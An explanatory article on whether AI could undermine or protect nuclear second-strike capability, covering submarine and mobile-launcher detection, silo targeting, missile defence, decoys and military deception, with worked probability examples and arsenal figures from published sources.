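# AI, second-strike capability and uncertain collateral damage

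## What a second-strike capability is and how its survival is calculated

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat is credible only if the state making it could still retaliate after being attacked. A first strike is a nuclear attack made before the other side has used nuclear weapons, usually to disarm the opponent. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and still inflict damage the attacker finds unacceptable. Its retaliatory forces are the submarines, missiles, aircraft and command systems it would use to do so.

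Artificial intelligence could affect whether a second-strike capability survives, because many retaliatory forces rely on being hard to find and AI is good at finding faint patterns in large amounts of data. AI might also help a state hide its forces or keep sending orders after an attack. Leaders considering a strike must also guess at the collateral damage, which is harm to people and things other than the target, including the attacker's own population, its allies and neutral states.

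The idea that survival matters more than the size of an arsenal comes mostly from Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed the common belief that two nuclear-armed states automatically deter each other. The essay caused an instant sensation when it was published as an article in January 1959, according to The Defense Post (2024). The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never arrive. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack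 aimed at it. He added that a single old atomic bomb could destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground.

### How retaliatory forces survive

A missile silo is a hardened underground concrete shaft that protects its missile against everything except a very close hit. Everyone knows where it is, so its survival depends mainly on that hardening. Dispersal also helps, because a single warhead cannot destroy more than one silo if they stand far enough apart. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the United States keeps 400 intercontinental missiles in silos. A missile with several independently aimed warheads weakens the protection, since a single such missile can threaten up to ten silos. Leaders may then feel pressure to launch before they lose their missiles, and Russia and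 the United States have for decades kept missiles on high alert for this reason. China has about 320 silo launchers for one type of missile and perhaps 150 warheads for them. An attacker that could not tell the loaded silos from the empty ones would have to target them all.

Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry a missile and move between hiding places. Russia and China rely on them heavily. The United States has none, partly because the public would not put up with nuclear weapons on its roads, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A near miss will wreck a launcher, so launchers survive by moving and by hiding under netting, in tunnels or in the Russian forest.

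Bombers are even softer targets, and they are based at known airfields. They survive by dispersing to other bases and by taking off on warning. Unlike missiles, they can be recalled, so a government can launch them on doubtful evidence of an attack. But few are in the air at any moment. The average American bomber flew about 31 hours a month, or four per cent of the time, although Wohlstetter noted a widespread impression that a third of the force was always airborne and ready for combat.

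Missile submarines depend on concealment. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. According to SIPRI, the United States has 14 missile submarines, Russia 13, China six, and Britain and France four each, though some are always in port or under repair. Each American submarine on duty carries roughly 80 to 100 warheads. Staying hidden also makes it difficult for a submarine's own government to communicate with it.

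### Three ways to defeat a second strike

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, divide the attacker's options into three. The attacker can destroy the victim's weapons before they are launched, block the launch order by disabling nuclear command and control, or use missile defences to intercept what the victim launches. Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders a launch. The first two options are forms of counterforce, an attack on an opponent's weapons and command systems. Countervalue is an attack on cities and the economy, and most threats of retaliation are ultimately countervalue threats.

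Wohlstetter had a longer list, of six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear:

1. operate safely and affordably in peacetime;
2. survive the attack;
3. make the decision to retaliate and communicate it;
4. reach enemy territory;
5. penetrate the active defences;
6. destroy the target in spite of shelters and evacuation.

The three modern routes to defeat correspond to the second, third and fifth hurdles on the older list, which is still useful because it shows trade-offs. Polaris, the first American ballistic missile launched from submarines, looked excellent at the second hurdle and doubtful at the third. Its small size also left less room for the decoys that would help it past the fifth. A force that fails at any hurdle fails altogether, so an attacker can choose the one where the force is weakest.

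### Arsenals and treaties in late 2026

The SIPRI estimates for January 2026 are the best public figures.

| State | Deployed warheads | Usable stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| Britain | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
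| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

"Deployed" means on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the Chinese and Indian figures in that column are very uncertain. None of the columns gives the number of warheads that would survive a surprise attack. That number is easiest to estimate for Britain, which has 225 warheads and always keeps one submarine at sea, carrying about 40 of them. If an attack came without warning, those 40 might be all that survived.

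SIPRI estimates that China's stockpile grew from about 600 warheads to about 620 during 2025. The Pentagon expects the stockpile to pass 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, as Cook (2026) reports in *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump*.

No treaty now limits any of these forces. New START, which Russia and the United States signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. He also wanted the United States not to build up its missile defences, according to a Reuters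 report on the Bulgarian news site Fakti (2026). That condition makes sense because a capped arsenal protects Russia less if more of its warheads would fail to get through.

President Donald Trump turned the offer down, and his administration called for a new agreement that would include China. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that as of December there were no negotiations with Russia or China. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The United States and Russia also stopped declaring official data on their deployed forces when New START ended, so outside estimates of what each could lose or keep in a first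 strike now rest on weaker evidence.

### The arithmetic of survival

If a state has *n* submarines at sea and an attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, the attacker destroys them all with probability *p*ⁿ, and at least one survives with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ.

If an attacker has a probability *p* = 0.95 of destroying any given submarine, independently of the others, a lone submarine survives 5% of the time. With ten submarines, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so at least one survives about 40% of the time. Raising *p* to 0.99 reduces that figure to about 10%, and the attacker would need *p* of about 0.999 for a 99% chance of destroying all ten. Larger forces are harder to eliminate. Against 200 mobile launchers, an attacker with *p* = 0.99 would still miss at least one about 87% of the time.

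To retaliate, a submarine must survive, receive its order and get its missiles through. Suppose a surviving submarine receives its order with probability 0.8 and gets its missiles through with probability 0.9. Each of the ten submarines then retaliates with probability 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.036. The chance that at least one retaliates is about 31%, compared with a 40% chance that at least one survives. Even 31% is an overestimate, because it assumes that orders are lost independently, when the destruction of one command centre could cut off several submarines at once.

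The same objection applies to the whole calculation, and it matters more than the exact value of *p*. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the boats would be lost for unrelated reasons, such as one captain's mistake or one lucky patrol aircraft. A breakthrough in sensing would be a common cause. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the attacker has a method that exposes every submarine, and a 10% chance that it does not, in which case each boat has a 50% chance of being lost. The probability of losing any given boat is still 0.95 (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), but the probability of losing all ten is just over 90%. The chance of at least one survivor is therefore about 10%, compared with 40% if the losses were independent.

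The change is far greater for a fleet that is hard to find. If each of ten submarines has an independent 0.05 chance of being lost, the chance of losing them all is about one in ten trillion. If there is also a one-in-a-hundred chance that someone has learned to detect submarines throughout the ocean, the chance of losing them all rises to about one in a hundred, and building more submarines of the same kind would barely reduce it.

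A common cause can also hurt the attacker, because a hidden flaw in the new method may make it fail against every boat on the same day. The attacker would learn of the flaw only when the other side retaliated. In the example with the 90% chance, the unlucky attacker faces five surviving submarines on average.

The main technical argument for keeping different kinds of retaliatory force is that silos, truck-mounted missiles and submarines should not all fail for the same reason. Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms-control negotiator, doubted in the 2021 essay *The Standstill Conundrum* that this separation would last. She expected dense networks of sensors, with AI to sort their data, to expose both mobile missiles and submarines within 20 or 25 years. Her forecast is better supported for mobile missiles, because it starts from imaging satellites that already exist, than for submarines, where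 it depends on quantum sensors that were only beginning to leave the laboratory.

### How much surviving force is enough

A 40% chance that one submarine survives may be more than enough for deterrence or far too little, depending on what the attacker would accept. In 1959 an article in what is now Air & Space Forces Magazine, also titled *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, described a growing school of "minimum deterrence", which held that falling behind in the arms race did not matter so long as the United States could destroy Soviet cities. The magazine rejected this view and called for a force that would be overwhelming even after a first strike. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Rafael Loss, 2019) argues that a disarming strike requires near-certainty about every weapon, because even one working warhead could do unacceptable damage.

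Wohlstetter thought this reasoning too optimistic. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. Civil defence could also increase the number of weapons needed. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000, but the same result would take about 60 if the city had strong shelters and over a thousand if it had deep rock shelters. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) asked whether guaranteeing, say, ten million Russian deaths would be enough to deter a general war.

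Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, turned the question into a planning standard called assured destruction. American forces had to be able to absorb a first strike and then destroy the attacker as a functioning society. This required much more than a few bombs, but it also gave planners a stopping point, because weapons beyond it would add little to deterrence. When both superpowers could meet the standard, the result was mutual assured destruction. Neither was content with this. As Loss recounts, both kept acquiring counterforce weapons, and under American doctrine nuclear forces are still meant to limit damage if deterrence fails.

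British and French forces are closer to the minimum. Both governments sized them to get through Moscow's missile defences, not to match the Russian arsenal. One surviving submarine with 40 warheads is probably enough to deter a government that is safe and has time to think. Wohlstetter's harder case was a government that expects to be attacked anyway, or to lose something vital if it waits. Such a government is choosing between two disasters, and a small retaliation may look like the lesser one.

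### Two senses of "AI deterrence"

One of the two meanings of "AI deterrence" is nuclear deterrence that relies on AI, for instance to watch for attacks, maintain missiles or route communications. Kristensen and Korda report that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems, and that analysts assume it mostly does supporting work, such as predictive maintenance and training simulators, well away from launch authority. Russia was in talks with China and the United States about a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals, according to a South China Morning Post story relayed in The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026).

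The other is deterrence aimed at a rival's AI programme. The fear is that an advanced AI system could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others. Under one proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to such a lead, and the threat need not involve nuclear weapons.

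Lalwani and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that as long as nuclear deterrence holds, even a large lead in AI will not let one nuclear power dominate another, but an AI that broke deterrence might. A state's reasons for threatening a rival's data centres therefore depend partly on how confident it is that its own submarines could still deliver a second strike.

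## How AI could help an attacker find and destroy retaliatory forces

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired some 88 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from truck-mounted launchers. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, allied aircraft flew about 2,400 sorties over suspected launch sites in western Iraq to find the trucks, with very little success. A government trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to do far better, on its first attempt. It would have to detect a trace of each weapon, recognise it, track the weapon until a warhead reaches it, destroy all the weapons at nearly the same time and shoot down any that escape.

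The political scientists Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that computers have made retaliatory forces much easier to find and destroy. More accurate missiles threaten hardened silos, and better sensors threaten forces that rely on concealment. In a summary for Harvard's Belfer Center, they still called finding mobile forces a major challenge, though an easier one than in 1991.

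AI would help an attacker mainly by processing intelligence data. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, reports that AI already helps analysts sort raw intelligence and pick out concealed or moving targets from background noise. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, accepted that machine learning could do this in principle but cautioned that an attacker would need the results in real time for a disarming strike.

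### Mobile launchers

A picture of a missile truck goes out of date quickly. A launcher driving at 40 km/h can be anywhere within about 9 km of where it was photographed after 14 minutes, a plausible flight time for a missile fired from a submarine. If the picture is already an hour old when the missile is fired, the radius grows to about 49 km and the area becomes about 28 times as large. Revisit time, the interval between satellite passes over the same place, is therefore very important to the attacker. Ordinary cameras also don't work through cloud or in darkness, so most proposals rely on radar.

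Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, calculated how well a planned American constellation of 21 radar satellites could track 20 Chinese launchers. Each satellite would orbit at 1,000 km and have a given place in view for about 13 minutes before another took over. This coverage is almost continuous on a map, but buildings, hills and trees block radar beams that arrive at a low angle, and the moving-target mode does not work on vehicles almost directly below the satellite. In Li's three examples of sheltered roads, the radar had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting a launcher on two of them and almost no chance on the third, which was lined with trees.

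The radar also has trouble tracking a target it has already found. It detects moving vehicles by a slight change in the echo's frequency, which depends on how fast the vehicle is approaching or receding. When a truck stops or turns, the signal can vanish. When the signal returns, a person or a program must decide which vehicle in the area is the original target. Better software would help with this pattern-recognition problem, but not with trees that block the radar.

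Li also calculated that if the United States knew where the launchers were, it would need between 2 and 16 warheads for each one moving at ordinary road speeds, and it had more than enough to destroy all twenty. The outcome therefore depended on tracking, and Li concluded that neither country could be confident of an advantage. The calculation assumed a small Chinese force without effective early warning and an American system that was still being planned. If a launcher reflected only a fiftieth as much radar energy, the attacker would need about 200 satellites instead of 21, which Li thought too costly. Cheaper satellites would weaken that part of the argument.

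A higher orbit can also close the gaps between passes. Chen's *3 satellites to track all?* describes a Chinese radar satellite that observed an oil tanker from 35,800 km up, where a satellite stays over roughly the same part of the world. The tanker was about 340 metres long, much longer than Li's 18-metre launcher.

Recognizing launchers is also difficult because they are rare and trucks are common. Suppose a program examines a million truck-sized objects and wrongly flags one in a thousand, raising about 1,000 false alarms. If the country has 200 launchers and the program detects 95% of them, 190 of its about 1,190 alarms are genuine, and it misses ten launchers. A second sensor could rule out most of the false alarms, but it would have to search the whole country again to find the missing ten.

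Lieber and Press tested their argument by mapping how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could cover. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, found the analysis impressive but thought it could leave an exaggerated impression, since Lieber and Press conceded in a footnote that the results do not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia and China. Even the North Korean case is open to dispute, because 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) judges the country's road-mobile launchers highly survivable once they have dispersed to the field.

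Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate how much China could retaliate after a first strike by the Soviet Union in 1984 or the United States in 2000 or 2010. In all three cases, Chinese retaliation was far from assured. Wu took this as evidence that China sets a very low bar for effective deterrence, and that an attacker's doubt may be enough to deter. In an earlier talk hosted by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2019), Wu judged it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity. The model covers nothing after 2010, so it cannot show what recent advances in AI would change, but it suggests that China lived for decades with the kind of vulnerability that people now fear from AI.

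All these estimates go out of date quickly. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), describes the launchers and the hunt for them as evolving in response to each other.

They also matter less in a surprise peacetime attack. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime. A surprise attack would catch these launchers at known locations, and the attacker would still need to find only the submarines at sea. Tracking the launchers becomes essential once the victim has raised its alert level, as it probably would in a crisis.

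### Submarines

Because seawater blocks radar, the search for submarines relies mainly on low-frequency sound, which travels far. But this sound bends and scatters, as Winter-Levy explained to 80,000 Hours, and commercial shipping keeps adding noise while submarines get quieter.

AI could most plausibly help an attacker by combining many clues that are too weak to use alone. Sonar may register a faint sound from a submarine, a magnetic detector may pick up the disturbance from its steel hull, and satellite radar may sometimes show its slight wake on the surface.

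Suppose ten submarines are hidden in a search area of 300,000 cells, so the odds against any one cell containing a submarine are about 30,000 to 1. Suppose also that a weak signal is twice as likely to appear over a submarine as over empty water. One such signal leaves the odds at about 15,000 to 1 against. Ten independent signals from the same cell multiply the odds in favor by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which still leaves them at about 29 to 1 against. Fifteen make it slightly more likely than not that the cell contains a submarine.

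A system that could gather fifteen faint clues for every cell, day and night, would make submarines much easier to find. But the strengths of the clues can be multiplied together only if the clues are independent. A storm, for example, interferes with radar by roughening the surface and with sonar by making the water louder. Several sensors can then be wrong for the same reason, so fifteen readings may provide only as much evidence as four or five independent ones. AI can learn to correct for some of this, given enough examples of real submarines in bad weather, but examples of a rival's submarines are scarce.

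Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more optimistic about finding submarines. Pimpale proposes a dense constellation of radar satellites to look for wakes, along with laser satellites that could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. The radar method works only in certain conditions, and the lasers need clear weather. Pimpale accepts that both would give only temporary position fixes, and that underwater drones would have to track the submarines continuously.

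That last step looks weakest. Winter-Levy notes that most underwater drones have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, and that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. Some would have to operate in waters where the other side could sabotage them. AI could make each drone much better at navigating on its own, but it is less clear how AI would let a small machine keep pace with a nuclear-powered submarine for months or report its findings through seawater.

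History gives some support to both sides. According to Press, the United States at times tracked and trailed every Soviet missile submarine during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union often did not know how exposed its boats were. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because the safest part of an arsenal can become the most vulnerable without any sign of the change. Winter-Levy attributes the American success partly to noisy Soviet boats and partly to geography, since Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, while American submarines have direct access to the Atlantic and the Pacific. Winter-Levy also cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who examined the likely moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

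Public measurements could narrow this disagreement, but navies keep theirs secret. Ludvik observes that Lieber and Press had to rely on Cold War data about Soviet submarines, which can show only how vulnerable submarines were then. Press's chapter, six years later, gives no measured detection rate for an AI system either. Its main advice is to judge sensors as a system, because critics tend to pick out the flaws of one new device at a time. That is fair, but outsiders are even less able to test a secret system of sensors than a single device.

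In *AI and International Security*, OpenAI researchers Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made a century of ordinary progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first deployed, undersea sensing would be fifty years of ordinary progress beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

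The tenfold rate is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues say they avoid predicting timelines. They show convincingly that the science might advance faster than a fleet can be built, which takes decades. Whether the rate is realistic depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If sea trials that cannot go any faster take up a fifth of a research programme's time, and AI does everything else ten times as fast, the whole programme runs only about 3.6 times as fast. Discoveries also have to be turned into working sensors in the water before they threaten a submarine.

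### Silos and the problem of timing

Attackers already know where silos are, and better guidance has made silos easier to destroy without much help from AI. Lieber and Press (2017) calculated the chance that one American warhead would destroy a silo built to withstand a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. Between 1985 and 2017, that chance rose from about 54% to about 74% for land-based missiles and from 9% to 80% for the best submarine-launched missiles.

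An attacker can raise the odds of destroying a target by sending more than one warhead. Planners used to limit themselves to two per target, because the explosion and debris from one warhead can destroy the next, a problem called fratricide. Press argues that greater accuracy has largely removed this limit. Greater accuracy also allows smaller warheads, which could reduce the number of deaths.

If each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a silo, two independent shots destroy it 96% of the time. An attacker that fired two warheads at each of China's 320 or so silo launchers would leave about 13 standing. A third warhead for each silo would reduce the number to about three, but the attacker would then need 960 warheads for the silos alone.

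The calculation also assumes that the missiles are still there when the attacker's warheads arrive. A government that detects an attack may launch on warning, before the first warhead lands. Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the situation and give the order, and that missiles fired from nearby could arrive in under ten. Cyberattacks might delay the order further. AI wouldn't shorten the flight time, so the attacker would have to move the fast weapons into position beforehand without causing alarm.

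The timing is harder still when an attacker must destroy several kinds of target. Press notes that an attack on mobile forces may take time, which would warn silo crews. Striking the silos first would likewise warn the submarines and mobile launchers. The attacker therefore has to hit every target within the same few minutes, in weather that suits its sensors.

### Operations before launch

The US armed forces already have a doctrine for stopping missiles before they are launched, known as "left of launch". The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the first public use of the phrase to a 2014 memo between the US Army and Navy chiefs. The doctrine covers sabotage and cyberattack as well as air or missile strikes on launchers. A 2019 US missile-defence review grouped such attacks with interceptors and the hardening of possible targets. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned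 Scientists objected that this was a first-strike capability presented as defence.

The documented role of AI is narrower than the doctrine. The US Air Force gave a $200 million contract to Rhombus Power, which sells AI for strategic decisions and reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. Its system made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 proved accurate. That 78% accuracy rate covers all the product's predictions and is not a detection rate for launchers. But a disarming strike that relied on roughly that level of accuracy would very likely fail, since ten independent predictions would all be right only about 8% of the time.

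The New Republic also credits AI with the intelligence behind Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli bombing of Iran. But the contracts and memos it cites concern prediction and missile defence, and do not show what AI did in those strikes.

The same tools can calm a crisis. Rhombus officials say that during a flare-up between India and Pakistan, their system identified activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is more worried about the long run. He thinks it is especially destabilising if AI is widely used to watch other states' nuclear forces continuously, because this could erode those states' confidence in their forces.

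### Intercepting the survivors

Missile defence gives an attacker some room for error, though not much at present. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success. If it fired one at each of the 40 warheads that a single British submarine carries, about 22 would be stopped and 18 would get through.

Missile defences are improving. According to Press, new semiconductors have made American ship-based radars 35 times as sensitive, so a few ships could cover an area the size of the United States. Longer range also allows a method called shoot-look-shoot, in which the defender fires once, checks the result and fires again only if the first shot missed. If each interceptor has a 55% chance of hitting, firing two at every warhead stops about 80% of them. Shoot-look-shoot stops the same share with an average of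 1.45 interceptors per warhead. Press thinks defences could now "mop up" the few weapons that survive a first strike, but does not expect them to be impenetrable.

Pimpale's plan goes much further, with about 100,000 interceptors already in orbit. It needs that many because satellites keep moving, and most are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. If one in a thousand were close enough when a submarine fired, 100,000 interceptors would provide 100 shots. The plan resembles Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s American project that the government dropped because of its cost. The United States is again pursuing space-based interception through a programme called Golden Dome.

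The fleet's cost depends almost entirely on the price of each interceptor. Pimpale's example uses round figures of $10 million for an interceptor and $1 million for the missile it has to stop. At $10 million per interceptor, the fleet would cost $1 trillion. Pimpale then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the total to $10 billion. But this is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts in the same article that AI will cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold. After a tenfold reduction, the fleet would cost $100 billion and each interceptor would cost as much as the missile.

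Putting interceptors in orbit makes the cost comparison worse for the defence. If only one interceptor in a thousand is within reach of a launch, each extra missile fired from the same area at the same time requires another thousand interceptors. Even at $100,000 each, those interceptors would cost $100 million to counter a $1 million missile. A space-based shield therefore makes economic sense only after a first strike has destroyed nearly all of the other side's retaliatory forces.

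### Could a large AI lead do all of this at once?

Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things that an attacker must achieve together: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever is left, and overcome the nuclear taboo, meaning leaders' moral reluctance to use these weapons at all. Pimpale's central claim is that the expense of doing all this, rather than physics, has protected deterrence so far. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s a country with a large lead in AI could automate most of the engineering and build the satellites, drones and interceptors faster than its rival could counter them.

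The evidence for such a fall in cost comes mostly from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. Both are largely mental work. If AI made all of it free, the other 31% to 51% of spending would remain, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of making and launching the hardware. Some of that is possible. Pimpale gives the example of star trackers, which satellites use to find their orientation. They can cost over $100,000 although their parts may cost only a few thousand, and most of the difference goes on development and testing. Still, the published figures are better evidence for a large saving than for a tenfold one.

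Even with an independent 90% chance of achieving each of the six, the attacker would achieve all of them only 53% of the time. A large AI lead would improve the odds of achieving each one, but a flaw in the AI could also affect several of the systems it had designed.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani put more weight on the attacker's need for certainty. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The attacker could test the tracking in advance. American forces practised following Soviet submarines for decades, and a modern tracking system could run for years against real patrols. But nobody can rehearse the strike itself, in which untried weapons have to work against every target within minutes while the victim tries to make them fail. Ludvik adds that great powers have had crises with small nuclear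 states whose arsenals they might have been able to destroy, and none ended in a disarming strike.

This is a good reason to doubt that the leading country would attack out of the blue, but it is less reassuring about coercion. Pimpale describes a second path, in which the leading country builds its systems openly and lets its rival conclude that resistance is hopeless. Pimpale estimates that the leading country would need two to five years to break out once its AI lead was large enough. The rival would see much of this coming and have time to respond, but it would have to guess how well the new systems worked. Press notes that even AI sceptics concede that AI will make the operators of nuclear forces less confident that their own weapons would survive.

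## How AI could hide and protect retaliatory forces

The operators of nuclear forces can use AI too, and they know better than the attacker where their weapons are and what those weapons look like to every kind of sensor. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that machine learning increases this advantage. A state can photograph and measure its own launchers as often as it likes, then use the data to work out how to disguise them. Its opponent has to learn from a few noisy observations, some of which the state may have staged.

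Armies have used deception less than this advantage would suggest. Geist and Blumenthal, who were both at RAND, blame haphazard planning and commanders' reluctance to put effort into a trick that might fail. British planners persuaded Germany to expect the 1944 landings at the Pas-de-Calais instead of in Normandy, but a ruse that the enemy sees through does more harm than using none.

### Disguise and unpredictable movement

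AI could make deception more systematic. In a generative adversarial network, one program generates fakes, a second program (the detector) is trained to identify them, and each improves using the other's results. The technique is best known for producing photographs of people who do not exist, but it could also produce false sensor readings of missile launchers. A state could also run the detector on its real launchers to find the features that give them away before a rival finds them.

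Launcher crews can easily fix some predictable habits once someone notices them, for example by choosing hiding places at random. Suppose a launcher has twenty hiding places, but its crew spends 60% of its time at three of them. An attacker that has learned the pattern can aim at those three and catch the launcher 60% of the time. If the crew chooses each move at random, the same attack succeeds only 15% of the time, and more computing power won't improve the attacker's guess. Random movement does not help, however, against a satellite that tracks the launcher to its new site.

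A state can also try to mislead the recognition software directly. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the Chinese army is teaching troops "counter-AI warfare". The troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed false data into an opponent's systems and to overload its computers with noise. They also practise noticing when their own AI is wrong. The law of war allows much of this. *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (Opinio Juris, 2026), which discusses machines deceiving other machines, treats military deception as legitimate, with fairly narrow exceptions.

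Experts have disagreed about whether such tricks would be enough. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a RAND workshop in May 2017 at which 19 people, mostly specialists in AI or national security, discussed whether AI could track a rival's retaliatory forces. A group of mainly nuclear experts concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, thought that states could prevent this because most machine-learning methods are inherently open to manipulation. The second group knew more about the software, which gives its doubts some weight, but these were a few people's opinions about the methods of 2017.

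### The arithmetic of decoys

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and gives each one nine convincing decoys. An attacker that cannot tell them apart must destroy 1,000 objects. The lowest figure in Li's calculation for a moving launcher is two warheads. At that rate, the attack would take 2,000 warheads, more than the 1,770 the United States has deployed.

A classifier, a program that sorts objects into types, would help the attacker a great deal. If it correctly identifies 95% of launchers and 95% of decoys, it flags an average of 95 launchers and 45 decoys. The attacker then has 140 targets and needs only 280 warheads. But the classifier also mislabels an average of five launchers as decoys, which leaves them among the 860 objects the attacker spares. The chance that it misses no launchers is about 0.6%.

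The attacker could look again with a different sensor and strike anything that either sensor flags. If the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, the chance of missing at least one launcher falls to about 22%, but the target list grows by about 43 decoys. A third independent look would cut that chance to about 1%. Decoys therefore lose most of their value against several good sensors, unless the defender can build decoys that fool all of them.

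But 95% is a generous assumption. Nine in ten objects are decoys, so a program that called everything a decoy would be right 90% of the time and find no launchers. The attacker also needs examples to train a useful classifier. Geist and Blumenthal point out that spotting fakes depends on knowing what real ones look like, and that a state can spoil its rival's examples by adding signs of fakery to its own real signals.

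Whether decoys are worth the money depends on how much a convincing one costs. If a decoy costs a tenth as much as a launcher, buying nine for each launcher adds 90% to the cost of the force and gives the attacker ten times as many targets. If it needs its own engine, crew and escorts and costs half as much as a launcher, nine decoys cost as much as four and a half launchers, and the state might do better to buy real ones. Decoys that drove themselves would be cheaper to run. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay about whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, treats camouflage and decoy vehicles as cheap, and cites this as one reason an attacker would struggle to destroy every target.

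### Why AI may favour deception

Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) turns these ideas into a general argument that AI may help hiding more than finding. It disputes the belief that enough sensors and computing will eventually make everything visible. According to Karadeniz's (2025) review, also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist bases this objection on the limits of reasoning under uncertainty, which make total awareness unreachable. The book proposes "fog-of-war machines", systems that combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception to keep an opponent confused.

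The attacker's main technical difficulty is information fusion, combining reports from many sensors to estimate where many targets are. Ten vehicles and ten new sensor reports can be matched in about 3.6 million ways, and a second set of ten reports raises the number to about 13 trillion. Real programs use shortcuts that usually give the right answer without checking every combination, but these shortcuts rely on assumptions about how the targets behave. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that a defender could exploit those assumptions.

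Geist makes a stronger claim in his book, according to the political scientist James Fearon's essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Geist argues from theoretical computer science that no AI, however advanced, could solve the fusion problem well enough for a disarming strike. This is harder to accept because such results usually show that no fast method gives an exact answer in every case, whereas the attacker needs a good answer in only one. But the attacker also has to know that the answer is good, and a shortcut that is right 99% of the time gives little assurance of being right about hundreds of targets at once.

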